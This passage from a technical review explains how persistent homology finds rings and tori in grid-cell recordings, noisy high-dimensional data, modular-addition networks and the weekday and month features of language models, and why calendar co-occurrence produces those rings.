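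The two angles give the rat's position within one tile, but many places in the box share the same pair of angles. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces* (2025) reconstructs the rat's paths through the box by following the angles continuously as they wrap around.

### Finding modules without a map

In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) removed the need for spatial maps. They reanalysed several recordings, including some of mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. For each pair of neurons, they measured the correlation between the two neurons' firing at delays of up to a few seconds. They then grouped neurons with similar patterns of correlation, without using the animal's position at either step.

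They first analysed 483 grid cells from one of Gardner's rats without sorting them, and two visualisation methods showed no recognisable shape. Clustering by correlation picked out 75 of the cells, whose barcode had three long H1 bars. One of the three angles followed head direction, and the other two followed the axes of the grid. These cells respond to both direction and position, and Gardner and colleagues had left out cells of this kind.

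In a mouse, Hermansen and colleagues found a group of 211 neurons with a torus barcode both when the animal explored a box and when it ran on a wheel, and each neuron kept the same place on the torus in both settings. In another mouse, which ran along a virtual track, they found three groups of 25, 49 and 65 neurons with the same structure. They found 17 more groups in 118 other recordings, counting only groups whose firing matched a hexagonal torus better than a square one.

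Running in a straight line can reveal a two-dimensional surface because a straight path at a slant to the tile wraps around the torus repeatedly, passing through a slightly different place each time. In the virtual-track recordings, the activity appeared to visit all parts of the torus. The match between the torus and the track was much less stable. It drifted, broke down quickly when the experimenters dimmed the visual cues, and returned when they restored them.

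Of the grid-cell studies, this one is the closest to the search one would want to run on a language model, where nobody has sorted the activations by concept. But the search was not blind, because most of the neurons came from a brain area known for grid cells, and the analysis used between three and eight principal components depending on the dataset and a different clustering threshold for nearly every data source.

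### A different shape with the same barcode

Other shapes, such as a hollow sphere with two circles attached at a single point, also have one piece, two loops and one cavity. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) calls this example "Mickey Mouse" because the circles resemble ears. Its barcode has the same four long bars as that of a torus, so counting bars cannot distinguish the two.

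Their test uses the cocycles that come with the H1 bars. A cocycle α gives each edge a number of turns, and two cocycles can be multiplied to give a number for each triangle abc:

(α ⌣ β)(abc) = α(ab) × β(bc)

This is the cup product. On a torus, the product of the two loops' cocycles adds up to one over the surface, because the loops cross and together sweep out the surface. In the Mickey Mouse shape, we can place all of α's turn on one ear and all of β's on the other. No triangle has an edge on both ears, so the product is zero. The cup-length is the largest number of cocycles whose product can be nonzero. It is 2 for a torus and 1 for the Mickey Mouse shape.

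Ivshina and colleagues applied the test to all 27 combinations of module and condition in Gardner's data. The open box has nine recordings because three modules were recorded there on two days.

| Condition | Recordings | Torus barcode, Gardner and colleagues | Cup-length 2, Ivshina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open box | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Wagon-wheel track | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| REM sleep | 6 | 5 | 2 |
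| Slow-wave sleep | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 24 | 17 |

The test supports the waking results well, but it confirms a torus in fewer than half of the sleep recordings. In two waking recordings, the barcode had the right number of long bars, but the cavity appeared only after the longest-lived loop had died, so the loops and the cavity could not belong to one torus.

A torus can be present even when the test fails to find it. Ivshina and colleagues used only 500 of the 1,200 points, and they suggest that this thinning, low cell counts or mixed modules may explain the failures. In their noisiest simulations, the test found the torus in none of five trials with 150 points and in four of five with 250.

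The Mickey Mouse shape was an unlikely explanation. On each ear only one angle changes, and on the sphere neither needs to change, so the two angles would rarely vary together. Gardner and colleagues knew that other shapes share the barcode, so they computed the angles and plotted them against the rat's position on the floor. Similarly, He and colleagues treat the holes in a barcode as candidates until the decoded angles make sense in physical space. This check is convincing for a rat in a box, but someone who does not know what a shape represents has nothing to plot the angles against, and would need something like the cup-length test much more.

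### How much depends on brain rhythms

di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, questioned whether hexagonal maps are really what makes the torus detectable. They replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 1. To compute it, they compare a barcode with an idealised copy that keeps only the long bars a torus should have and shrinks the rest to the shortest length present. The score is one minus a normalised distance between the two barcodes, calculated separately for H1 and H2.

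Most open-box recordings scored above 0.6 on both, but two did not. S1 scored 0.60 for H1 and 0.34 for H2. The second-day recording of module R3 scored 0.45 for H1 and 0.56 for H2, and appeared to have a third long loop. It also failed the cup-length test, so it is probably the weakest of the open-box results. Adding the direction-sensitive cells to one R1 recording cut its H1 score from 0.75 to 0.23, even though they nearly doubled the number of cells.

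di Sarra and colleagues then moved every spike in time by a small random amount. Up to a point this made little difference. Beyond a critical size, which ranged from 103 to 484 milliseconds depending on the module, the torus disappeared from the barcode while the hexagonal maps remained almost unchanged. A rat takes several seconds to travel between neighbouring patches, so the shifts were too small to blur its position much. They are, however, close to the periods of two rhythms in the cells' firing, theta at about 8 cycles per second and eta at about 4.

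Simulations supported the same conclusion. Di Sarra and colleagues gave 75 unconnected artificial neurons hexagonal firing patterns. When shared rhythms modulated the firing rates, the barcodes resembled those from real grid cells. Without the rhythms, the scores were lower and varied more between runs, and the cavity typically appeared only as the loops died.

Using only the 15,000 most active moments helps explain this. In the real data, choosing moments at random instead greatly weakened the torus. When cells share rhythms, high activity tends to come at the peak of a cycle, when many cells fire together and the pattern is relatively clean. Without shared rhythms, high activity mostly means that some neurons happened to fire more than usual, so choosing the most active moments favors noise.

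These experiments are good evidence that rhythms affect whether persistent homology can detect the torus, but weaker evidence that rhythms create it. The link to the balance of eta and theta is based on only six modules, and di Sarra and colleagues studied only the open box. Gardner and colleagues found a torus in four modules even during slow-wave sleep, which they identified partly by its weak theta rhythm. Slower rhythms might have the same effect during sleep, but nobody has tested this on these recordings.

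### What the torus says about the wiring

Continuous attractor models explain the torus through connections between grid cells. They work much like ring attractor models of head direction, except that the stable states form a torus instead of a ring. In feedforward models, grid cells instead learn their firing patterns from inputs that already carry the animal's position, such as place cells, which typically fire in one part of a room. Both kinds of model can produce a torus. Di Sarra and colleagues produced one using artificial neurons with no connections between them, and they take this as support for feedforward models.

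*Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (Benas, Fernandez and Kropff, 2024) simulated 100 grid cells that learned from 225 place-like inputs while a virtual animal explored a box. The cells also had fixed connections to each other, arranged as a torus, a ring or an open stripe. A torus barcode appeared in 82 of 100 runs with the ring and in 76 with the torus. The stripe also produced a torus on average. Without connections between the grid cells, their maps did not line up and no torus formed.

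Benas and colleagues did detect the wiring when they transposed the data. Normally each point is one location, described by the firing rates of all the cells. They instead made each point one cell, described by its rates at all locations, so that cells with similar maps lie close together. With ring wiring, 86% of runs gave a ring, and with stripe wiring, 97% gave a shape without loops. With torus wiring, only 27 of 100 runs gave the full torus barcode. Another 69 had the two loops but no cavity, probably because a cloud of 100 points was too sparse to show it.

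A reviewer of Benas and colleagues' paper objected that a torus is expected whenever grid maps are aligned, so the result is little evidence about attractors. Another pointed out that removing the connections from a trained network with learning switched off hardly changed the maps. The connections therefore seem to matter for learning the maps rather than for keeping the activity on the torus from moment to moment. Benas and colleagues replied that a real network never stops learning, and that their maps gradually become misaligned if learning continues without the connections.

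The more serious objection is that nothing in the model makes cells keep the same positions on the torus in different rooms or during sleep, and different runs of the simulation arranged the cells differently. Gardner and colleagues base their case for an attractor on this stability, which persists under conditions that change how place cells fire together. They allow that feedforward inputs may also contribute, perhaps most of all early in development.

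Newer evidence from rat pups makes that last possibility less likely. Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, found rings in the pups' entorhinal cortex by the ninth day after birth and tori by the tenth. At that age the pups' eyes and ears were still closed, and they did not start exploring until around day 15. The torus gradually aligned with landmarks in the room only after exploration began. A model that learns its grid from place-like inputs during exploration cannot easily explain a torus that exists beforehand. Neither can the ring-wired network, because its second dimension comes from those inputs.

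An attractor built into the network is therefore the best current explanation. The barcodes are part of the evidence for it, but most of the evidence comes from comparing the same cells in different rooms, during sleep and at different ages. The recordings don't show whether the connections are laid out as a torus from the start or whether an initially random network adjusts itself until its activity forms one.

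## Tests on data whose shape is known

Persistent homology detected the ring and the torus in the activity of at most a few hundred cells at a time. A language model activation has thousands of coordinates, and most of its variation is unrelated to any one concept. Tests on computer-generated shapes, simulated neurons and small networks trained on arithmetic are a better guide to how well the method will work on these activations, because we know the correct shape in advance.

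### A ring in 4,096 dimensions

The loop through the seven evenly spaced points lasted from 0.87 to 1.95, a death-to-birth ratio of 2.25. A test can place their circle in a 4,096-dimensional space and add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every coordinate of every point. That standard deviation is only 5% of the circle's radius, so the points would barely move in a plot of the circle's plane.

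The noise in the other 4,094 dimensions does the damage. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, prove that two points a distance δ apart have, after the noise, an expected squared distance of

δ² + 2σ²d

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of dimensions. Here the second term is 2 × 0.05² × 4,096, or about 20.5, and it is the same for every pair.

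| Steps apart on the ring | Distance without noise | Squared distance without noise | Squared distance with noise | Distance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 21.23 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 2.45 | 22.93 | 4.79 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 3.80 | 24.28 | 4.93 |

The loop now lasts from 4.61 to 4.93, and the ratio has fallen to about 1.07. Even this is an overestimate, because the table gives averages and the distances in any one sample vary by about 0.05. The loop appears only when the longest gap between neighbours closes, and it disappears at the shortest three-step distance, so a typical ratio is closer to 1.04.

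Using more points does not help, because with this noise even immediate neighbours are more than 4.5 apart. A hundred evenly spaced points gave a ratio of about 28 without noise, but with it they also give about 1.07. Averaging 100 noisy copies of each of the seven points reduces the noise to 0.005 per coordinate and brings the ratio back to about 2.05. But averaging the Tuesday activations in a language model requires knowing which ones are Tuesdays, so this doesn't help in a search for a concept that nobody has named.

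Under a well-known theorem, small changes in the points cause only small changes in the barcode, but this offers little protection here because the noise moves each point by about 3.2, more than three times the ring's radius. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) distinguishes this kind of stability from robustness to large disturbances and outliers, which the Vietoris–Rips complex lacks. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) prove that if the number of points stays fixed while the number of dimensions increases, the births and deaths of the loops move ever further from their true values, while the lengths of the bars stay bounded.

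PCA is the obvious remedy, since the ring needs only two dimensions. Hiraoka and colleagues show that a rescaled form of PCA stops the births and deaths from drifting away, but that with few points the leading components still consist mainly of noise. In tests with 1,000 points, Damrich and colleagues found that PCA could work well on a circle if they kept the right number of components. Keeping too few damaged the shape, and keeping too many brought back the noise. Gardner and colleagues could use the theory of hexagonal firing to justify keeping six components for grid cells, but nobody has a comparable theory for an unknown concept.

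### Replacing the straight-line distance

Damrich and colleagues looked for a better distance for persistent homology. They sampled 1,000 points from each of five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, a circle pinched almost into a figure of eight, a sphere and a torus. They placed the shapes in up to 50 dimensions and added noise of up to 0.35 per coordinate. To score the barcode of a shape with m holes, they took the difference in length between the m-th longest bar and the next one, as a fraction of the m-th bar's length. They set the score to zero if every bar had a death-to-birth ratio below 1.25. This rule would also reject the seven-point ring in 4,096 dimensions.

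With straight-line distances, the score for a circle of radius one in 50 dimensions fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. At a noise level of 0.25, these distances failed to detect the loop in about 30 or more dimensions. At both thresholds, the total noise variance, σ²d, is about 2. It is about 10 in the 4,096-dimensional example, so straight-line distances would almost certainly fail there too.

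Several established refinements did little better than straight-line distance. Fermat distances, which exaggerate long distances relative to short ones, made no difference on the circle. Distances based on neighbour strengths, like those Gardner and colleagues used for grid cells, brought only a modest improvement. The distance-to-measure method, which penalises isolated points, failed even earlier than straight-line distance. It deals with outliers. These are the main problem in two or three dimensions, where noise pushes some points into the middle of the ring and fills the hole early. In 50 dimensions the middle stays empty, and the loop disappears because all the distances become nearly equal.

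Two distances did work, and both start with a graph that joins each point to its nearest neighbours, for example its nearest 15. This helps because the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so it changes their order much less than their size. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the noise adds 20.5 on average but varies by only about 0.5 from pair to pair, while the true squared distances on the ring range from 0 to 4. With enough points, most of a point's nearest neighbours should therefore still come from its own part of the ring.

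The simplest distance on such a graph is the length of the shortest path. But a single stray edge across the ring creates a shortcut and can destroy the loop. Diffusion distance and effective resistance avoid this by using random walks, which take all paths into account.

Diffusion distance imagines two walkers starting at points i and j and moving at random along the edges. It compares the probabilities of where they will be after t steps:

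d(i, j) = √V · ‖(pᵢ − pⱼ) D^(−1/2)‖

Here pᵢ and pⱼ list the two walkers' probabilities of being at each point, D contains the number of edges at each point, and V is the sum of those numbers. If i and j are in the same well-connected region, the walkers' probabilities soon become nearly identical. A stray edge has little effect because few walks cross it.

Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps a walker takes from i to j and back, divided by V. In large graphs this number depends almost entirely on how many edges i and j have, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version that subtracts this local effect. They prove that the corrected version sums the squared diffusion distances over all but the shortest walks. Both distances emphasise the smoothest patterns on the graph, and on a ring the two smoothest are the cosine and sine of the angle.

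On the circle in 50 dimensions, effective resistance and diffusion distance both gave nearly perfect scores up to a noise level of about 0.3. They also worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as straight-line distance did, though they too eventually failed. The torus was harder. With 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than straight-line distance and diffusion distance did badly, but both did better than straight-line distance when Damrich and colleagues sampled the torus more densely. None of the methods found a false loop on the sphere.

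Damrich and colleagues then tested the methods on six single-cell gene activity datasets with between 10 and 5,156 dimensions. Dividing cells switch genes on and off in a repeating cycle, so biologists knew which loops to expect. The malaria parasite data should contain two, one for replication in red blood cells and one for transmission between humans and mosquitoes. The usual distance for these data did not detect them, while effective resistance and diffusion distance detected both with scores above 0.9. These two distances also did best across the six datasets, but Damrich and colleagues picked the best settings for each method on each dataset, which is possible only when the answer is known. They report that the two distances were not very sensitive to the settings.

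### Simulated neurons

The rest of an activation contains other concepts with their own structure, so random noise is a crude substitute for it. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, tested a closer match by mixing different kinds of simulated neurons. They calculated how each simulated cell would fire along a real rat's path over 1,000 seconds, then thinned the resulting 5,000 points to 1,000. They counted a torus as recovered if exactly two H1 bars lay above the largest gap in bar lengths.

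Kang and colleagues found that about 20 ideal grid cells were enough for reliable recovery, close to the 15 that Schøyen and colleagues needed. With realistic randomness in the spikes, they needed about 80. A recording of 100 seconds could be long enough. Kang and colleagues also replaced the cells with random mixtures of several cells, whose maps no longer looked like grids, and this made almost no difference. That is encouraging for language models, where a concept is usually spread over many coordinates.

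Irregular cells were a more serious problem. When Kang and colleagues shifted each cell's firing patches at random, or gave each cell a slightly different grid, adding cells helped only up to a point. Beyond that, each extra cell added more irregularity than information about the torus, and they could not recover the torus however many cells they used.

Unrelated cells also interfered with recovery, which was reliable only when grid cells made up more than about a third of the sample. Few concepts in a language model are likely to account for a third of an activation.

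A mixture of grid cells and head-direction cells, two populations that each have their own shape, should form a torus with three angles. It did when the two groups were reasonably balanced, but when one was much larger, the barcode contained only that group's shape. A loop missing from the barcode may therefore be present in the data but masked by a stronger one.

Two grid modules should form a torus with four angles, but Kang and colleagues could not reliably recover it at first. The rat had visited every part of each module's tile, but the enclosure held too few tiles for it to cover all combinations of positions in the two tiles. When they shrank both grids to a quarter of their size, the four loops appeared. A language model might likewise have separate rings for the weekday and the hour, but they would form a visible torus only if the text included most combinations of the two.

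### Small networks that add on a circle

In modular addition, sums wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Researchers train a small network to take two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and give the remainder when a + b is divided by p, which is often a prime such as 59. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token and has to learn a vector for it. As *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes, study after study has found that training arranges these vectors in circles:

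Eₐ ≈ (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which determines the order of the numbers around the circle. For example, 7 comes right after 0 when p = 59 and k = 17, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies.

Researchers first disagreed about how the networks use these circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had described a "clock" algorithm, which multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks use a "pizza" algorithm instead. These networks average the two vectors, which gives a point inside the circle. With w = 2πk/p, the point is

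cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The averages of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza the average is in. This is difficult when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is close to the centre. With several circles, the network can use one to compensate for pairs that are difficult on another. In one network, Zhong and colleagues measured 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

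*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that the clock and pizza algorithms are much more alike than they first seemed. In its account, both kinds of network use each frequency to narrow the answer to a group of candidates, then combine the groups.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went on to compare the shapes inside the networks. They start from the finding that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is approximately

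cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and ψ are fixed shifts that the neuron learns. They prove that if φ equals ψ in every neuron, the activity of all neurons with the same frequency depends only on cos θₐ + cos θ_b and sin θₐ + sin θ_b. The points then fill a disc. If the two shifts are independent, the activity keeps both angles separately and the points form a torus.

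To tell the shapes apart, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used persistent homology to compute Betti numbers, which count the pieces, loops and cavities in a shape, at each layer. They did this for all 3,481 pairs of inputs, with 100 training runs for each model.

| Network | First layer | Later layers and output |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the two vectors | mostly a disc | disc or circle |
| Transformer with fixed attention ("pizza") | mostly a disc | disc or circle |
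| Transformer with learned attention ("clock") | mostly a disc | disc or circle |
| Receives the two vectors side by side | torus | circle |

The results match the theory well. They are also evidence against a separate clock algorithm, because the supposed clock networks form the same disc as the pizza networks. PCA supports this independently. In one of the original clock networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons, while the torus needed four components of about equal size.

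The method misclassified some rings as discs because their holes were too small to detect. Every output classified as a disc that the researchers checked by hand was a ring. In the pizza formula, the output shrinks by a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which for p = 59 can be as low as 0.027, so the ring extends almost to its centre. Variation in the strength of activity closed the hole in the ring formed by head-direction cells during non-REM sleep in much the same way.

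Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also sorted the neurons by frequency before computing barcodes, which let them study one circle at a time. They could do this because they knew the task and had a grid of all possible inputs.

### Watching a loop form during training

Networks trained on modular addition often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. Researchers call the late, sudden improvement on new examples grokking. A network can memorise examples without arranging numbers in a circle, so the circle should appear in its activations around the time of grokking.

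Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, tested this with p = 113, 149 and 197, training on 20 to 30% of the possible pairs. In transformers with p = 197, the longest H1 bar of the token vectors stayed at about 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 when the networks began solving new examples. The rise came after 15,000 to 20,000 training steps with 30% of the pairs and after 35,000 to 45,000 with 20%. Simpler networks without attention showed a larger rise, to about 0.3. The barcodes covered all the frequencies at once. Several circles together form a more complicated curve than a single ring, so additional bars were to be expected, and the longest bar did have structured shorter ones beside it.

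As a control, Tang and colleagues scrambled some of the training answers. With up to 10% scrambled, the transformers still generalised and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, they memorised the examples but never generalised within 60,000 steps, and the link between the barcode and accuracy largely vanished. Long training alone therefore does not explain the loop. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, which have no obvious circular structure, no dominant loop formed.

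The transformers' barcodes changed about 1,000 steps after their accuracy did. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network finds a working solution first and organises its geometry afterwards. *Beyond Neural Collapse* also reports that the last layer usually becomes organised before the token vectors do. However, Tang and colleagues saved each network only every 500 steps, so the delay covers just two saved versions. The simpler networks had no delay.

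A long H1 bar can indicate a loop, but it does not prove that the numbers are in the right order around it. *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked the order in networks trained with p = 97. The longest H1 bar again jumped during grokking, and the angle around the loop then matched the numbers almost perfectly.

### When recovery works

Straight-line distances are good enough when the total noise variance is well below twice the ring's squared radius. A neighbour graph tolerates much more noise but needs a dense sample, especially for a torus. The shape must also account for a large share of the differences between points, and researchers often ensured this by first selecting the right cells or neurons. The data must cover the whole shape, including the combinations of angles on a torus, and the points must not spread inwards far enough to close the hole.

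It is also hard to tell whether recovery has worked without knowing the data's true shape. The largest-gap rule that Kang and colleagues used can give the right number of loops by accident. Damrich and colleagues applied it to a very noisy circle using Fermat distances. The rule correctly indicated one loop in nine out of ten trials, but in eight of them the longest bar came from noise.

They also tried resampling the data and looking for loops that kept reappearing. With straight-line distances and noise above 0.1, the loop that reappeared most consistently was never the real one. It was always the real one with diffusion distance, so repetition is useful evidence only if the distance is suitable.

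Damrich and colleagues traced the longest-lived loops back through the single-cell data and found that several were biologically implausible. The equivalent check in a language model is to read the text that produced each point, in order around the loop, and see whether it follows a recognisable cycle.

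## How the weekday and month rings were found and why they form

Engels and colleagues found rings for the weekdays and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by sorting SAE directions into small groups, giving each group two statistical scores, and inspecting the plots by eye. They didn't use topology. Later work explains that the rings form because months that are close in the calendar appear near each other in text more often than months that are far apart. A model that learns this pattern tends to arrange the months in a circle.

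### Scoring a feature that needs two dimensions

For their search, Engels and colleagues needed a way to test whether two coordinates belong to one feature. They call a feature reducible if it is either separable or a mixture. It is separable if some rotation and shift of its plane gives independent coordinates a and b, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). In a mixture, the inputs fall into two groups that never overlap, and at least one group takes up fewer dimensions than the whole feature. If a model gave each breed of dog its own direction, those directions together would form a mixture, because text about a poodle would move the activation only along the poodle direction.

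Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Mutual information is zero when a and b are independent and grows as one becomes a better predictor of the other. A ring has high mutual information at every rotation, but a Gaussian cloud scores zero because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and estimated the probabilities on a 40 by 40 grid.

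The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the points x that a narrow straight band can cover:

M = max P( |v·x + c| < ε √E[(v·x + c)²] )

The direction v and offset c set the angle and position of the band. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. If three breeds of dog sat at the corners of a triangle, a band along one side would cover two thirds of the points. The best band covers about 22% of the points on a perfect ring, and 29% (two of the seven clusters) if the points form seven tight, equally common clusters.

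A good candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Neither index detects holes, so a filled disc would also count as irreducible.

### Searching the dictionary for clusters

An SAE could rebuild every point on a ring from two directions and an offset, but both directions would have to be active almost all the time, and SAE training penalises activity. So the SAE tends to learn many directions spaced around the ring and use only a few for each point. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so a clustering algorithm can group them.

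Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial points from two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. Nearly every direction the SAE used lay in one of the two planes. When the researchers set the number of clusters to two, they recovered both circles almost exactly.

They then took about 25,000 SAE directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and sorted them into 1,000 clusters by similarity. For each cluster, they used the SAE to reconstruct activations from only the directions in that cluster. This removes most of the unrelated variation that would otherwise dominate the distances between activations. They ignored tokens on which no direction in the cluster was active. They ran PCA on the reconstructed points, computed both indices in the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and averaged each index across the four planes.

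Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the clusters by hand and found what appeared to be rings for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The indices agreed fairly well with this visual inspection. When they multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index, the weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000. A different way of combining the indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th. Checking only the top ten clusters on either list would therefore have missed the months, though not the weekdays.

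Mistral 7B's SAE at layer 8 had 65,536 directions, too many for the same clustering algorithm. Engels and colleagues instead linked each direction to its two most similar ones, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000. They found the weekdays and months again, with "weekend" placed sensibly between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The similarity threshold had to be in a middle range, because a low one merged everything into a single cluster and a high one left every direction by itself.

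The researchers found no other clearly irreducible feature in Mistral, and they could not say why so few interpretable shapes appeared in either model. They may have failed to recognise interpretable shapes in some high-scoring clusters. Most such features might need more than two dimensions, the clustering method might be too weak to find them, or few might exist.

The rings usually showed up best in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, meaning how strongly the feature was active, which also set the ring's radius. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the shape is better seen as a cone. The activity of the head-direction cells also formed a cone during non-REM sleep, when their long H1 bar disappeared. The weekday cluster's barcode could lose its long H1 bar in the same way if the cluster included many weakly active tokens. Dividing each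 reconstructed activation by its length would remove most of the variation in intensity and turn the cone back into a ring.

### Why calendar distance produces harmonics

The simplest setting in which to explain the rings is a word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the explanation starts from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j share a short window of text. Their normalised co-occurrence is

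Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This value is zero if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. Training a model such as word2vec is approximately equivalent to finding vectors whose dot products match M. Because the vectors have a limited number of dimensions, they can represent only the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

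Now number the months from 0 to 11 and suppose that the co-occurrence of months m and n depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that M = C(m − n). December and January then count as neighbours, like June and July. Each row of this 12 by 12 matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. To find its eigenvectors, let ω = e^(2πi/12), multiply the matrix by a vector with entries ω^(kn), and write d for m − n:

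Σₙ C(m − n) ω^(kn) = ω^(km) Σ_d C(d) ω^(−kd)

The sum on the right doesn't depend on m, so the vector is an eigenvector and the sum is its eigenvalue, λₖ. Because C is the same in both directions around the calendar, k and 12 − k share an eigenvalue, and their two eigenvectors combine into a cosine and a sine. For each k from 1 to 5, month m therefore has the coordinates

√(λₖ/6) · (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12))

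Each such pair is a harmonic of order k, which goes around a circle k times a year. Order 0 is the same for every month and disappears when we subtract the average. Order 6 has only one coordinate, which alternates between two values. If co-occurrence falls steadily with the distance between months, the first harmonic usually has the largest eigenvalue, and a plot of the top two principal components shows the months in order around a ring.

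For example, let C be 1 for a month with itself, 1/2 for neighbouring months, 1/4 for months two apart, and so on down to 1/64 for opposite months.

| Order k | Eigenvalue | Share of the variance between months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

The familiar flat ring accounts for less than half of the variance here, and the loop as a whole takes up eleven dimensions.

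The higher harmonics also make the loop harder for persistent homology to detect. In an embedding that reproduces M in full, the squared distance between two months is 2(C(0) − C(d)), which gives 1.00 for neighbours and 1.37 for months four apart. The loop is born at the first distance and dies at the second, so the ratio of death to birth is only 1.37. If we keep only the first harmonic, the twelve months form a flat, regular ring with a ratio of 3.35. The ratio for real months would also depend on how often a month's name appears near itself, which doesn't follow the same pattern. Still, projecting onto a few leading components would help here even without noise.

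Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence of two months did depend mainly on the interval between them, and it fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The resulting word embeddings formed the predicted loop, and so did activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The theory predicted the relative sizes of the harmonics better than their absolute scale.

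May was out of place in the word embeddings because "may" is also a common verb. In Gemma, it was also out of place when the prompt was only the month's name. When the prompt was the full sentence, May's position improved from layer to layer as the model used the context.

### Bent loops and the ring of years

In the first three principal components, the second harmonic bends the ring of months into a saddle, which Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had already found similar bending in Mistral's weekdays and months. They took the SAE reconstructions from Engels and colleagues' search, scaled each to length one, and plotted the first three components. The loops rose and fell along the third component, which the original two-dimensional plots did not show. OpenAI's text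 embeddings of colour names and calendar dates also formed bent loops, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel.

Modell and colleagues explain the loops through topology, without using word counts. If a concept's values correspond one to one and continuously to the model's vectors, the vectors must have the same topology as the concept, so a circular concept gives a loop.

To relate lengths as well, they assume that the cosine similarity of nearby values is a smooth function g of the squared conceptual distance δ². The unit vectors for two nearby values are then about √(−2g′(0)) · δ apart. Adding up small steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept, however the curve bends. The exponential decay that Karkada and colleagues measured would break this assumption for values very close together, because similarity would fall in proportion to δ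 instead of δ². This makes no difference for twelve evenly spaced months.

The years are a more serious problem for the flat plots. The years 1900 and 1999 are far apart in time, but Engels and colleagues describe the years of the twentieth century as circular. Modell and colleagues treat the same GPT-2 activations as an open curve. They measured each year's position along the curve by linking every point to its ten nearest neighbours, and the resulting order had a rank correlation above 0.99 with chronological order.

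The co-occurrence theory also predicts an open curve for years. Its coordinates are still waves, but they do not complete whole cycles between the first year and the last. In Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss those years together. Such a curve can look nearly closed when we plot only two of its components. A barcode computed in more dimensions could help distinguish it from a closed loop, provided the ends of the curve stay well apart.

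### Removing the months' effect on each other

Karkada and colleagues found that months still form a ring in the right order without information about how often they appear together. They describe the test as removing every sentence that names two months, but they actually edited the co-occurrence matrix, setting each pair of months to the value expected by chance. They then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They left May out of the analysis because of its double meaning.

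The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August", so December and January have similar neighbours even if they never appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this with a much smaller matrix of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. They again erased the links between months, and the months still formed a ring. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

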